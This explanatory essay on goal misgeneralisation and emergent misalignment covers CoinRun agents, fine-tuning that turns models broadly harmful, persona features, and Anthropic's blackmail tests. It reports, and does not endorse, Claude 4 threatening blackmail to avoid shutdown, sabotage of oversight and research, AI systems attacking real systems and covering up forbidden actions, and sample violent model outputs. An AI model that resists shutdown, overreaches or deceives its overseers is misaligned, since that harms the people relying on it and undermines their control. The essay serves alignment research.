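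Sometimes even the developers' intention doesn't settle which goal is right. An agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the developers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and the training mazes contained no evidence either way.

### Moving the coin during training

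The CoinRun failure is easy to correct once somebody knows about it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often in tests, and randomizing more levels helped further. Even with the 2% change, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost little reward in training. If it still hit the coin about 55% of the time in the randomized levels, it would miss the coin in about 900 of 2,000 such levels, or roughly 0.9% of a training set of 100,000.

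In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Varying the reward's position worked less well in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had to find cheese that had always been in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Developers can't assume that the amount of variety that worked in one game will be enough in another.

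Telling a wrong goal from ordinary incompetence is a separate problem, for which the researchers propose a formal test. They compare two explanations of the path that an agent took:

P(path | goal-directed) = Σ P(path | goal R) × P(R)

P(path | not goal-directed) = Σ P(path | fixed rule d) × P(d)

The first sum covers possible goals, and the second covers fixed ways of responding to each position without a goal. If the first sum is larger but the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was over 99.9% for an agent that went to a target's old location, and about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The sums quickly become too large to compute for complicated environments, and somebody first has to choose the probabilities of all the possible goals.

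### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a related failure in chat assistants, which they called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers intend, especially in harmful ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for.

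OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on these examples, then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

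In one example from their replication, Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither had the same effect. The teaching result is more informative because it shows that security flaws in the training text are not enough to cause the change, and that it also matters whether the user asked for them.

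Before fine-tuning, the model had learned acceptable responses to a betrayal and to questions about world government. Fine-tuning on the coding examples changed those responses, although none of the examples covered either case. The new responses therefore had to come from something the model had learned earlier.

### A character that fits the examples

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning selects a character. A base model learns from its training text how many kinds of people write, including villains and internet trolls, and post-training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. New examples can make another character more likely:

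P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

Suppose that training examples could come from either a helpful assistant or a malicious one, and that the malicious one starts out a million times less likely. Suppose also that each piece of unrequested insecure code is twice as likely to come from the malicious assistant. Twenty examples multiply its odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, making the two characters equally likely. Forty examples make the malicious one about a million times more likely. But if a teacher asks for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay at a million to one for the helpful assistant, even after 6,000 examples. Fine-tuning adjusts weights instead of calculating these odds, but the example shows why the wording of the request could matter so much.

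Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They broke its internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then added 1,000 of these features to the model's activity, one at a time, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the strongest, which corresponded to a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

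Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in areas such as health and law, and it became misaligned on other questions too. The researchers take this as a sign that the malicious character already existed in the model, because a reward is only a number and contains much less information than a written example. A model rewarded for insecure code sometimes described itself in its intermediate reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

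Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origin of such features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Adding individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Training a model without those stories would be a stronger test of whether they are the source.

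The examples also fit a less alarming character, a helpful assistant that writes bad code. Such a model would be like an agent that goes for the coin, because it would match the training data without causing harm elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn this narrow solution, but only when developers add a loss penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. Without the penalty, training finds the broad solution, which has a lower loss and is less sensitive to small disturbances. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

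Harmless data can change a model's character too. In December 2025 experiments on what researchers call "weird generalization", a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds took on a broader nineteenth-century persona. Old bird names aren't malicious, so a loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Writers who used those names lived in the nineteenth century, so a character from that period fits the examples well. However, the effect is fragile, and simple measures such as adding context to the prompt can reduce it.

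*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the misalignment more to the loss of safety training. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the misaligned models' internal activity was close to the base model's in its measurements. They also found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. This fits the account, but it might only mean that some models are more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The strongest evidence against the account comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that training on bad advice made GPT-4o about as broadly misaligned whether or not it had first learned to refuse harmful requests. Both processes may contribute, since weakening the default assistant would make it easier for the model to adopt other characters.

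### How often fine-tuning has this effect

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, most of them twice with different seeds, on secure and insecure code. Each model then completed 240 sentences, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

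| Open model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | No effect | No effect |

GPT-4o's score fell by 2.38 points. Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect with both seeds, and those two have more than 200 billion weights each. Larger models were generally affected more (a correlation of 0.67). Three models showed a significant effect with one seed but not the other, so a developer who fine-tuned one of them only once could easily have missed the effect.

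The training data also strongly affects whether a model becomes misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with eight kinds of bad advice, including car maintenance. Their model trained on bad car advice responded to a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

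Advice may have a stronger effect than code partly because it resembles the test. A model trained to give advice that endangers patients has learned something close to the behavior that a question about harming people tests for. Wang and colleagues also note that their code-trained models tended to answer ordinary questions with code, and their scoring didn't count those answers as misaligned.

### Objections to the measurements

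Schreiber and Goldstein object that Betley and colleagues chose the eight main questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. The gap between 20% on those questions and 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance supports this objection, and means the headline figure overstates how often a user would meet the behaviour. But the effect still appeared on the 48 questions, and GPT-4o also became more misaligned on Schreiber and Goldstein's own 240 sentences, which don't lead towards harmful answers.

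The rates also depend on how the answers are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier work in which changing the judge or threshold substantially changed the misalignment rate for the same answers. That work also found that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but comparing insecure code with a control set is less affected by this problem when the same judge scores both.

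Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it was highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Their criticism applies most directly to attempts to reverse it. Wang and colleagues had completely removed a model's misalignment by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples. When Rao and colleagues repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Before relying on such a quick repair, a developer should check whether it has only changed the length of the model's answers.

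A forum post, *Narrow finetuning is different*, objects that these experiments don't resemble the way AI companies train their own models. Companies use a wide mixture of tasks, so their training loss covers much more of a model's behaviour than the loss in a narrow experiment, which leaves out nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. Fine-tuning on data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. When they trained a model on real coding tasks in which it could cheat, they found no broad misalignment, but deception and sabotage of oversight increased. The objection doesn't apply to customers who fine-tune a company's model on their own narrow dataset, which is an ordinary use of fine-tuning services.

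### Predicting and limiting the change

Developers have some ways to predict the effect. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before the model's answers showed any problem. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which most customers don't have.

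Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping the fine-tuning earlier. They saved a copy of each model every few steps and looked for the last copy whose alignment did not differ significantly from that of the secure-code version. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its alignment scores fell. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping in time preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they instead cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance.

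The averages make these results look more reassuring than they are. A difference may exist even if it isn't statistically significant. When the researchers used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Early stopping also failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared when the models had learned about 39% of the task. No run could keep 90% of the task and remain aligned.

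Inoculation prompting also changes the request in the training data, much as the control set for teaching did. Developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, so the examples no longer imply that the assistant is malicious. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, but the behaviour could return when a later prompt asked for it.

### Cases like the test

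Companies also try to fill these gaps directly, with examples of how a model should behave. Anthropic had to do this after its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, a model acting as a company's agent learned from emails that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat without tool use. They argue that when the model was in a situation with tools, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story. Many AI systems in science fiction behave badly. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

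The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas, and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option. In a second version, the team added instructions about matters such as honesty and respect for rules to the prompt, so that the responses explained why the assistant was declining. It then removed the instructions before training on the responses. In a third dataset, users described their own ethical problems and the assistant gave careful advice, but faced no dilemmas itself. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime.

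| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good actions only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical problems | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although it resembled the test much less. It also did best in a separate, broader check for misaligned behaviour. The broader check matters because a good score on the original test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on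 such dilemmas.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. The temporary instructions may have changed the responses in other ways, such as making them more deferential to people. The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no further training.

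Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the learned default. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories did not have to be about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This fits the explanation that fine-tuning selects among characters the model already has, since the stories make a good AI character more likely before fine-tuning on chats begins.

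More varied training examples helped here, as they did in CoinRun. The team added descriptions of tools to its ordinary safety chats, although no chat required a tool, and varied the surrounding instructions more. Behaviour in the agent tests then improved somewhat faster, because the training no longer linked good behaviour only to simple conversations.

### How far alignment training carries over

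Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Jack Lindsey, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team now spends more time tracing the causes of such behaviour and trying to anticipate what training will do.

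Kutasov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training on their first dataset generalised poorly, and they tested models trained on the better ones in a limited set of situations. They acknowledge that Claude Opus 4.5's perfect score on the blackmail tests doesn't guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

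*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more success with ten specific failures, including deception and flattery. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduced each failure. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But each failure already had a public benchmark the agents could use to measure progress. Nobody had a benchmark for violent answers after training on insecure code before Betley and colleagues discovered that failure.
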